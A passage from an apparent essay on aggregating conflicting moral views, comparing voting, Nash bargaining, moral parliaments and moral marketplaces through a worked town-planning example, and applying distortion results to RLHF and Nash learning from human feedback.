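The Borda count picks C, but if A withdraws, it picks B. The maximal lottery also picks B once A withdraws, this time with certainty. Under both rules, an applicant who doesn't get the job can affect who does.

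A maximal lottery doesn't share out chances fairly. In the town, it selects the Reserve with certainty, so Prosperity's residents get no chance of the Dam. They would have a chance if the council drew one resident at random and adopted that resident's choice.

### What the ballots leave out

Multiplying Equality's scores by ten switched the weighted sum from the Dam to the Reserve, but it doesn't change any of the votes. MacAskill calls a theory merely ordinal if any increasing transformation of its scores represents it equally well, and multiplying by ten is such a transformation. If the council votes, it therefore doesn't have to argue about exchange rates, which it may have no way to settle.

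The same feature hides real differences. Suppose biologists discover that the Dam would wipe out the last population of a fish, and its Nature score falls from 0 to −1,000. The Dam's weighted sum drops from 55 to −295, but its Borda score stays at 1.75 and it still wins, because it was already last in Nature's ranking and can't go any lower. The vote also wouldn't change if Prosperity's residents decided that the four plans were nearly equal but kept them in the same order. Voting therefore suits a planner who can't compare stakes, but a planner who can compare them even roughly loses valuable evidence by relying on it.

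### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested voting methods that do take stakes into account, using software that learns by trial and error in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a runaway trolley heads for a group of people, and the learner can step on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the learner actively causes.

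In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own voting program with a fixed budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The learner multiplies the votes by its credences and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to spend its budget as its own theory would recommend, given how the others spend theirs. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, and the method is distinct from the Nash bargaining rule.)

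When there was only one decision to make, saving any of the budget had no benefit, so both programs used all of it. The theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When the learner faced two trolleys in a row, the programs saved some of their budget if the first decision had low stakes.

Nash voting also missed compromises. In another world, the learner could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Under the deontological theory, these options scored 0, −1 and −4. Under the utilitarian theory, pushing the man was best, but diverting the trolley was nearly as good. Diverting was the obvious compromise when the credences were close, yet the learner almost never did it. It sometimes chose to divert when the programs had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical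 voting was part of the problem.

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, a form of variance voting, prevents tactical voting by basing each theory's votes on its actual scores, rescaled so that every theory's scores have the same spread. They average the spread over all the situations the learner meets, so a theory has more influence when its stakes are unusually high. This method chose the compromise and responded to the number of people on the track.

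Equalising the spread of the theories' scores, however, made the learner sensitive to an option that neither theory would ever choose. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday button, with a score of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one, the learner in many cases stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. Consider a single decision with five people on the track. Without the button, the theory with more credence wins. With it, doomsday accounts for so much of the utilitarian theory's spread that the difference between diverting the trolley and doing nothing counts for little, and the theory needs about 89 per cent of the credence to get the trolley diverted. Removing the button because both theories reject it only partly solves the problem, because a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring it back even with a tiny credence.

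Voting also went wrong when decisions came in sequence. In a world where the learner had to lie to a guard before it could push the man, one standard learning method scored each step under each theory as if that theory alone would determine the next step. This made the utilitarian vote for lying too strong, so the learner often lied and then didn't push the man. That outcome was worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Scoring each step by what the joint vote would do next almost eliminated the mistake.

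Ecoffet and Lehman ruled out random choice at the start. If the learner draws a theory at random for each decision, and a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours the doomsday button, the learner has about a 63 per cent chance of pressing it at least once in a thousand decisions. A learner using a maximal lottery would never press it, because theories holding nearly all the credence rank every other action above it, but the low-credence theory would then have no influence.

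The researchers built these worlds by hand, with two or three theories in each, and wrote the theories' scores. The worlds show how each rule can fail, but not how often such failures would matter in realistic decisions.

### Majorities and minorities

In the town, majority voting leaves Prosperity's residents with nothing and the Borda count leaves Nature's with nothing. Neither rule builds the Mixed plan.

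The Borda count can serve a large minority better than a majority vote does. Suppose Equality's residents move away and the town divides 51 to 49 between Prosperity and Nature. A majority vote chooses the Dam. The Borda count gives the Dam 1.53 points, the Reserve 1.47 and the Mixed plan 2, because both sides rank the Mixed plan second. The Mixed plan wins as long as neither side has more than two-thirds of the residents.

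This protection depends on Small works being on the list. Without it, the Mixed plan gets 1 point, the Dam 1.02 and the Reserve 0.98, so the bare majority wins. A majority that controls the agenda can remove the protection by deleting a plan that nobody ranks above third. On yes-or-no questions, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote.

People can also vote tactically. In the original town, Equality's residents rank the Reserve first, the Dam second and Small works third, only five points behind the Dam. If they swap the last two on their ballots, the Dam's Borda score falls to 1.55 and the Reserve wins with 1.65. The outcome may therefore depend on which group understands the rule best.

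*Metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* challenges the defense of outvoting a minority on the ground that the majority is more likely to be right. If there are moral facts independent of what people think, it is doubtful that the average voter identifies the right option more than half the time. If moral truth instead depends on convention or majority opinion, we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. Either way, the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem fail, so the council can't tell Nature's residents that losing the vote shows they were mistaken.

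A planner who takes a vote among her own theories risks outvoting the right one when the stakes are high. An outvoted group of residents can at least say what it stands to lose, but the council would have to consider more than the ballots to take that into account.

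## Bargaining and proportional shares

If a council only counts ballots, the residents who favor Nature cannot trade. In a negotiation, they could hold out for a plan they find acceptable, or concede something they care little about in return for something they care about more. Several philosophers similarly suggest that a morally uncertain person should do whatever representatives of the competing theories would agree to.

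### The Nash product

John Nash published the standard model of bargaining in 1950. It needs each side's scores for the options and a fallback, which is what happens if the talks fail. A value system's gain from an option is the option's score minus the fallback's. The Nash bargaining rule rejects any option that leaves someone below the fallback, and picks the option with the highest product of gains. To include weights, we raise each gain to the power of its weight:

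(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

Here uᵢ is the option's score under value system i, dᵢ is the fallback's score and wᵢ is the weight.

Suppose the town's fallback is worth zero to everyone. The product for the Mixed plan is 60^0.45 × 50^0.35 × 30^0.20, or about 49, and the product for Small works is about 39. The Dam and the Reserve have products of zero because each gives one value system no gain.

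Nash proved that the unweighted product is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one side's scores doesn't change the choice.
- No available option is better for one side and at least as good for the rest.
- Sides in identical positions end up equally well off.
- Removing an option that the rule wouldn't have picked doesn't change the choice.

The weighted version gives up the third condition so that a view with more credence, or more residents, has more influence.

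The first condition removes the need for an exchange rate between theories. Multiplying Equality's scores by ten changed the weighted sum's choice, but it multiplies every plan's Nash product by the same factor, about 1.6, so the Mixed plan still wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add that splitting a theory in two makes no difference, because the two exponents add up to the original weight.

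The rule needs no common scale because it compares proportional changes in gains. When two sides have equal weight, halving one side's gain is worthwhile only if the other's more than doubles. This favours compromise, and researchers have tested whether people judge compromises the same way.

### If the talks fail

Trade unions and employers usually know what will happen if they don't reach a deal. Bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so somebody has to choose the fallback that applies if there is no deal. The table gives each plan's Nash product under five fallbacks. A dash means the plan leaves at least one value system worse off than the fallback would.

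| Fallback | Prosperity, Nature, Equality | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **49.0** | 38.6 |
| Leaving the valley alone | 10, 30, 25 | – | – | **22.9** | 17.3 |
| Each value system's worst plan | 0, 0, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **31.0** |
| The same, with the waste dump added | −100, −10, 20 | 48.0 | **86.1** | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| A resident drawn at random decides | 45, 55, 55.5 | – | – | – | – |

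Three different plans win. A better fallback also gives a group more bargaining power. If Equality's residents scored leaving the valley alone at 30 instead of 25, the Mixed plan would bring them no gain and Small works would win, even though their views of the four plans would be the same.

Including the waste dump moves the choice from Small works to the Reserve because it lowers the fallback, even though every value system ranks the dump last. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting this kind of fallback, which would exclude the dump.

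The last row shows the lottery among residents, which gives the Dam a 45 per cent chance and the Reserve 55 per cent. No plan or other lottery is better than this one for all three value systems. If Prosperity's score is multiplied by 1.1 and added to the other two scores, the Dam and the Reserve each total 160, the Mixed plan 146 and Small works 123.5, so no lottery among them can total more than 160. The residents' lottery already totals 160, and any option better for all three would have to total more.

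### Bargaining compared with the weighted sum

Nash's theorem assumes that the bargainers can also agree on lotteries. With a fallback of zero, a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of the Dam and a 45 per cent chance of the Reserve has expected scores of 55, 45 and 54.5. Its product is about 51, which is higher than the Mixed plan's 49. So the rule selects the Mixed plan only if the council excludes this lottery, which is certain to leave either Prosperity or Nature with nothing.

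Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this objection with the case of James, who can't decide between a poverty charity and an animal charity because he is unsure how much animal suffering matters. Many people in his position want to split the money. The weighted sum can't favour a split if each extra pound does as much good as the last, whereas the Nash rule can. But the Nash rule ranks splitting the money no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one charity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the coin toss, and they count this against the rule.

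Their other main objection is that the rule's advice depends on how many decisions one considers together. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories.

| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
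| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one choice, she should let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. That choice follows each theory on the issue where it has more at stake. If she takes the decisions separately, no trade is possible and the rule recommends a coin toss for each. The weighted sum gives the same answer either way, as long as the two issues are independent under each theory. Bargaining can therefore take account of stakes without a common scale, but only when several decisions are made together. A council that decided on the valley together with ten other projects would have far more room for deals.

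The rule can also give a tiny minority a veto. Suppose the fallback is zero and 1 per cent of the weight goes to a Heritage view that scores Small works at 10 and the Mixed plan at 1. The Mixed plan still wins by about 47 to 38. It would win even if Heritage scored it at a millionth of a point, but if Heritage scored it at exactly zero, its product would be zero and Small works would win. Greaves lists a more extreme version as an open problem in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. If a planner gives any credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, no option can improve on the fallback for that theory, and the rule gives almost no guidance.

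In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, and that the best reason to disagree was bargaining's resistance to fanaticism. Their published article was less negative. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) quotes its conclusion that bargaining is "not obviously superior" but not clearly inferior either.

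### A parliament that votes by lottery

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out how this parliament might vote. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with a bare majority would never need to negotiate, so Newberry and Ord suggest proportional chances voting. The delegates negotiate, each casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ten delegates out of a hundred can then create a 10 per cent chance of something the others dread, so even a large majority has a reason to offer them a compromise.

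The drawback of deciding by lottery is that an option almost everybody rejects will sometimes win. Newberry and Ord's solution is to have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but then let the option with the most votes win. Real politicians would soon see through this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they keep believing in the lottery.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She has 30 per cent credence in a view that counts vertebrates but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10 per cent in a view that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. Her remaining 20 per cent is in a rule against eating pork. My Favorite Theory picks the pie and My Favorite Option picks the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle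 on the curry because none of the delegates strongly objects to it. This is only a plausible guess, since the example gives no scores for calculating a deal.

The town does have scores, and they show how hard it can be to predict a bargain. Before any deals, the Reserve has 55 per cent of the votes. But Prosperity's and Nature's delegates would both do better if they voted for the Mixed plan, which would then have an 80 per cent chance of being chosen.

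| Deal | Prosperity | Nature | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 55 | 55.5 |
| Prosperity and Nature back the Mixed plan | 48 | 60 | 36 |
| Prosperity and Equality back the Dam | 65 | 35 | 53.5 |
| Nature and Equality back the Reserve | 45 | 55 | 55.5 |

Equality's delegates can break up the first deal by offering Prosperity their votes for the Dam, which is better for both of them. Nature's delegates can break up the second deal by promising Equality to stick with the Reserve, which brings everyone back to the start. The parliament's choice therefore depends on when the talks end, or on whether every deal needs everyone's consent. Newberry and Ord don't formally model the bargaining, but they acknowledge a similar cycle, which they call a major theoretical defect, when delegates vote on options two at a time.

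### Splitting resources by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a simpler idea, which they call Proportionality. They think a donor should split her money between the theories she finds credible, according to her credence in each. In a case they call Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune. One theory she finds credible supports funding deworming pills for children abroad, and another supports funding local soup kitchens, so she should fund both in proportion to her credences. Some large donors already seem to follow this principle. Open Philanthropy, for example, divides money between "worldviews" that differ on moral and factual questions.

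The weighted sum rarely supports such a split. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected total is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This is highest when deworming gets everything.

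But Proportionality can go badly wrong if the decision-maker simply uses each theory's share as that theory recommends. In the Mining Safari case, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in Shaft A and twenty canaries in Shaft B. The decision-maker has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

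| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the two shafts would wash debris into both and kill every animal, the worst result on either view. (The story has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving if nobody blocks a shaft, which would make the third row 18 and 9.)

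In another case, Procreation, Jane finds total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception, equally plausible. If she splits her money between the two charities, the effects cancel out. Modelling the theories as agents that anticipate each other's choices doesn't help, because each would still fund its own charity whatever the other funded. But both theories also value anti-malaria bed nets, and giving all the money to those would be better according to both than splitting it.

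### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues' solution, Moral Marketplace Theory, gives each theory a representative who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. They choose the contract with the highest Nash product, and the proportional split is the fallback if they don't agree. The product is unweighted, but credences still matter because they set the size of each share.

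In Torn Up neither representative can offer the other anything, so the split stands. In Procreation, let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the outcome as 10f − 10c + 3m for the utilitarian and −10f + 10c + 3m for the anti-natalist. Both scores are zero at the fallback, and their product simplifies to

9m² − 100(f − c)²

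This is highest when all the money goes to malaria. With credences of 70 and 30 per cent, the utilitarian representative would have a stronger fallback and so would insist on more. About 34 per cent would go to fertility and the rest to malaria. Contraception would still get nothing, since funding it alongside fertility is wasteful according to both views.

Choices like Mining Safari are harder to divide, so Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the credence in their theory. Without a contract, Singer's representative expects 15 points and Kagan's expects 7.5. Blocking neither shaft would give them 16 and 8, so they agree to that. On the table's figures, maximizing the weighted sum would instead mean blocking Shaft B, which averages 12.5 points, compared with 12 for blocking neither.

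When no contract is possible, this approach decides by lottery. In a trolley case, the decision-maker has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man to his death to save two people, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The man therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative, like Newberry and Ord's, is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, so the man is not pushed. If the town's council required everyone's consent to a deal, it would build the Reserve under the same rule, and Prosperity's residents would get nothing.

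Choosing the most likely option also makes the stakes irrelevant when there are only two options. The decision-maker wouldn't push the man even if pushing him saved two million people and was only a minor wrong under the theory that forbids it. The lottery has a similar problem. Greaves describes someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Under Nash bargaining from a random draw, they should eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however serious the wrong might be.

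The same weakness can appear when dividing money. Suppose that soup kitchens do only 1 per cent more good per dollar than deworming according to the theory that favours them, while deworming still does five times as much good according to the other theory. With 40 per cent credence in the first theory and 60 per cent in the second, Jane still gives 40 per cent of her money to the soup kitchens, because their representative won't give up even a trivial advantage for nothing. Compared with giving everything to deworming, this split is less than half a per cent better by the first theory and about a third worse by the second. A second decision might give the representatives something to trade, so the marketplace, as with Jenny's choices, works better when it covers several decisions.

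Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the agenda should contain every plan the person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily settle both her questions at once, so she should. Nobody can plan a whole life in one sitting, which keeps the agenda to a manageable size. This is sensible for one person, but a council's members can usually manipulate its agenda.

### Fanaticism and demanding theories

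The marketplace largely avoids fanaticism, because a theory with 1 per cent credence controls only 1 per cent of Jane's money, however high the stakes are on that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining doesn't always avoid it, because an unlikely theory can prevail if the fallback would be disastrous according to the favourite theory and nearly harmless according to the unlikely one.

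The marketplace also reduces how much demanding moral theories require. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and could give it to a malaria charity instead. He is fairly sure of common-sense morality, which permits either, but has some credence in Singer's view that keeping the money is seriously wrong. Giving is permissible on both views, so it looks like the only safe choice. In the marketplace, though, common-sense morality's representative doesn't mind how George spends its share. If George has 10 per cent credence in Singer's view, he must give away 10 per cent of the money and may spend the rest on the car.

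This result is appealing, but it fits badly with the rest of the theory. If common-sense morality is indifferent, giving everything is better on one view and no worse on the other, so Nash's second condition requires it. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that both uses of the money are acceptable. They could defend this by appealing to ownership, since an owner with nothing to gain from a contract has no duty to sign it. That defence is easier to accept for people than for moral theories, because people can own things.

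### The same worldviews under different rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists, has built an online moral parliament that applies different rules to the same worldviews and projects. It scores each project under each worldview, based on whom the project helps, what kind of good it does and how risky it is. The rules then divide a budget or choose a single project.

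In one exercise, the researchers approximated the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their resources. They used a 2019 survey in which 67 per cent of respondents identified as utilitarians. The parliament considered nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
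| My Favorite Theory | Preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Instant runoff | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A broad mix, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The broadest mix |

Some of this variety comes from the spending model rather than the rules. The tool assumes that a project's benefit grows with the square root of its funding, so spreading money across projects is usually best even under a single worldview.

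The last two rules gave nearly the same result because deals are rare. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains why. Suppose two worldviews control $100 each and neither places any value on the other's favourite project. Pooling their money on a third project benefits both only if, by each worldview's values, a dollar does more than half as much good there as on its own favourite. Few projects meet that standard for worldviews as different as one focused on animals and one focused on future generations. Bets and loans between worldviews might be more common, but the tool can't model deals that extend over time.

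The rules can differ less when the worldviews have more in common. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* describes a parliament that represents six worldviews equally and divides money between projects against infectious disease. Expected choiceworthiness gives a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects, while maximin gives more to antiviral drugs, which two of the worldviews strongly favour. If the parliament has to pick one project, the Borda count and instant runoff both choose vaccine outreach.

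In another exercise, Rethink Priorities compared the charity evaluator GiveWell's judgements of how much different benefits matter with a version that also counts the welfare of farmed animals. Including animal welfare matters most for Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families.

| Project scores | MiracleFeet (club foot) | Malaria prevention | Heifer International | Contraception |
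|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 | 454 |
| With farmed animals counted | 1,169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |

If all the delegates use GiveWell's weights, expected choiceworthiness gives Heifer about 18 per cent of the budget. If half of them count farmed animals, Heifer's share falls. Assuming square-root returns, the scores imply a share of about 11 per cent under both expected choiceworthiness and the marketplace, and 5 per cent under maximin.

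Maximin gives Heifer a low share largely because of how the scores are scaled. The delegates who count animals give every project a lower score, so they are always the worst served, and maximin selects their preferred budget. If we tripled all their scores, GiveWell's delegates would become the worst served and Heifer's share would return to 18 per cent. The marketplace would still give Heifer 11 per cent, because tripling the delegates' scores doesn't change how they would spend their own share.

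## How much average welfare a rule can lose

Someone who favours the weighted sum could accept that voting and bargaining sometimes treat minorities better, but still object that they lose too much average welfare. Theorists test this objection by its own standard, average utility, and calculate how far each rule can fall below the best available average. The most detailed results concern language models, because developers train them on the choices of many people who disagree.

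### Measuring the loss

The measure is called distortion:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility the rule delivers)

The worst case is taken over every set of utilities consistent with the information the rule uses. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best possible average welfare, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

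Rankings can produce a very high distortion because they don't record how much people care. A majority of the town's residents prefer the Reserve, whose average score is 47 against the Dam's 55, so choosing it causes a modest loss. But the ballots would be the same if Nature's and Equality's residents hardly cared, scoring the Reserve at 1 and everything else lower, while Prosperity's residents still scored the Dam at 100 and the Reserve at 0. The Reserve would then average 0.55 and the Dam at least 45, more than 80 times as much. This ratio has no limit, because the majority could care even less.

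Theorists often rule out such cases by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale. Even then, the distortion of any rule that picks its winner without using chance grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) explain in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The best of these rules is plurality, which counts only first places, though few voting theorists recommend it. The Borda count has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Gölz and colleagues consider these results unreasonably pessimistic and get better results by assuming that people's choices are partly random.

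### What inconsistent choices reveal

Their setting is RLHF, in which developers fit one reward function to many people's choices between a language model's answers. To describe how people choose, Gölz and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person with utilities u, each between 0 and 1, prefers answer x to answer y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The number β (beta) measures how reliably choices follow utilities. When β is 5, someone picks the best possible answer over the worst 99.3 per cent of the time, but picks the better of two answers only 62 per cent of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1.

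Inconsistent choices are useful here because people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. Suppose the town's residents choose in this way, with β at 5 and their scores divided by 100. The Dam would then win 52.5 per cent of its comparisons with the Reserve, although 55 per cent of residents prefer the Reserve. Equality's residents prefer the Reserve by only ten points, so they would pick the Dam 38 per cent of the time.

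If developers could ask one person the same question repeatedly, they could work out how strong that person's preference is. But when they get only one comparison from each of many people, they see only a mixture of those people's preferences, and some information can't be recovered. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction like the one below.

Suppose a model can give any of 50 answers to a question. For 19.9 per cent of people, one special answer is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. For everyone else, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. With β at 5, the minority picks the special answer over any other 99.3 per cent of the time, and the majority picks it 37.8 per cent of the time. Overall, the special answer wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, because each person values those answers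 equally.

Each answer in a comparison is therefore equally likely to be chosen, so even unlimited data can't show which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199, while each of the others averages 0.080, but a rule has no way to identify it and will nearly always select one of the others. The minority feels ten times as strongly as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100 per cent of the time.

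With more answers and a weaker majority preference, the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. No rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate rule might identify the special answer from patterns in individual people's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies if the rule gives no more than an equal share of the probability to any option that loses every head-to-head contest. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

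The limit also depends on β being the same for everyone. In real data, someone who feels strongly but answers carelessly would look like someone who hardly cares.

### One reward for everybody

RLHF fits the reward function as if a single person had made all the choices. If people disagree, the result is a form of voting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against answers drawn at random from the set developers use.

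The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give each answer any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who choose y over z, and let r(y) be y's fitted reward. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) can't improve the predictions, which implies that

average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the share of wins that the fitted rewards predict. The right side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and several researchers later rediscovered it.

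The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If developers first replace each set of judgements with the majority's verdict, as some do, the rewards instead follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

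Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how the fitted reward underweights strong preferences. In a version of their example, 70 per cent of people prefer one answer by 1 unit of utility and 30 per cent prefer another by 10 units, with β at 1. The majority picks its favourite 73 per cent of the time, so that answer wins 51 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward, although its average utility is 2.3 units lower. A stronger minority preference wouldn't change this, because the minority already picks its favourite almost every time.

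A more general theorem assumes that rewards depend linearly on an answer's features and that the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then a weighted average of individual preferences. People whose choices vary more get more weight, and someone who always chooses the same way has almost no influence.

One proposed remedy is to fit a reward function that agrees with as many choices as possible, without trying to match the size of each majority. This recovers the right ranking if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because a majority then prefers an answer exactly when its average utility is higher. In simulations with AI personas calibrated to real users, the change reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. It can't fix the 70–30 example, where utilities are skewed and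 the majority prefers the answer with the lower average utility.

### A game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward function. It finds the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Each model gives an answer, and a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer. In equilibrium, each player's model wins at least half the time against any alternative. If the players can choose any probabilities, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery of voting theory. Like Nash voting, the method is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining rule.

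This is a robust rule, but it guards against the strongest rival model instead of protecting the worst-served value system. Surprisingly, that is enough to give the best possible guarantee on average utility. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Gölz and colleagues first show that for any two answers,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ β(L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y))

Here L is ¼, the slope of the choice curve σ at its midpoint, and ℓ is (σ(β) − ½)/β, the slope of the line from the midpoint to the point on the curve at β. The same inequality holds for models, because their win rates and utilities are averages over answers.

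Now let x be the equilibrium model and y the model with the highest average utility. The equilibrium model wins against y at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. Nash learning's distortion, U(y)/U(x), is therefore at most L/ℓ, which is the lowest that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person.

A model trained without constraints on the single fitted reward produces only the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the model's distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's. They also give a formula for a lower bound on the model's distortion, and this bound approaches β when β is large. The table shows what their formulas imply.

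| β | How often people pick the best answer over the worst | Nash learning | Single reward, at least | Single reward, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

If people get the easiest comparisons wrong 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning guarantees at least 43 per cent of the highest possible average welfare. Gölz and colleagues call this guarantee quite reasonable for a worst case.

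Nash learning doesn't always beat the single reward. In the 70–30 example, it makes the same mistake, because with only two answers it also follows the majority of choices. In the town, both methods pick the Dam when β is 5, which gives the highest average welfare. Nash learning's advantage is that its worst case is better.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. With this limit, the single reward can do much worse than the table suggests, because the model may have to choose between answers whose rewards are badly estimated.

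A small example adapted from the proof by Gölz and colleagues shows how a rule can lose average welfare. A hundred people compare answers A, B and C, with β set to 5 and utilities multiplied by 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97 people | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Utility for 3 people | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average utility | 19.4 | 3 | 97 |
| Comparisons won against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose 99 per cent of the answers drawn for comparison are C. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often people choose them over C. The 97 people nearly always choose C over either of them, so their preference for A over B has little effect on the rewards. The three people choose B over C almost every time but are indifferent between A and C, which is enough to give B the higher reward.

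This wouldn't matter if the model could learn to answer C. But suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and gives C so rarely that the limit on drift prevents it from learning to answer C. Training then moves the model towards B, which has an average utility of 3, when it could have moved to A, which has 19.4, a ratio of about 6.5. Now suppose β is 10, A is worth 10 to the majority, and an even larger share of comparisons involve C. Then one supporter of B in 5,000 people is enough to cause the same mistake, and the ratio is 500. In general, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

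Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares the answers that the model can give. A wins 71 per cent of direct comparisons with B, so Nash learning moves the model towards A. Its guarantee is the same with or without the limit on drift, as long as the benchmark is the best model within the same limit.

### A defence of the single reward

The example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which keeps the fitted rewards within a fixed range, and finds that the distortion in a representative case is proportional to βB, apart from minor factors. B caps the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting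 model gives it.

If the comparisons come from the starting model's own answers, the distortion is at most a constant times β, so the single reward is as good as any rule up to a constant factor. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The exponential result is consistent with this because its proof uses an extreme mismatch, in which the starting model answers C with probability below e^(−2e^β). When β is 5, that is less than one in 10^128. The logarithm of such a ratio grows exponentially with β, so a loss proportional to βB does too.

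| Where the comparisons come from | Single reward | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any independent draws, no limit on drift | Between about β and a multiple of β² | About β/2 |
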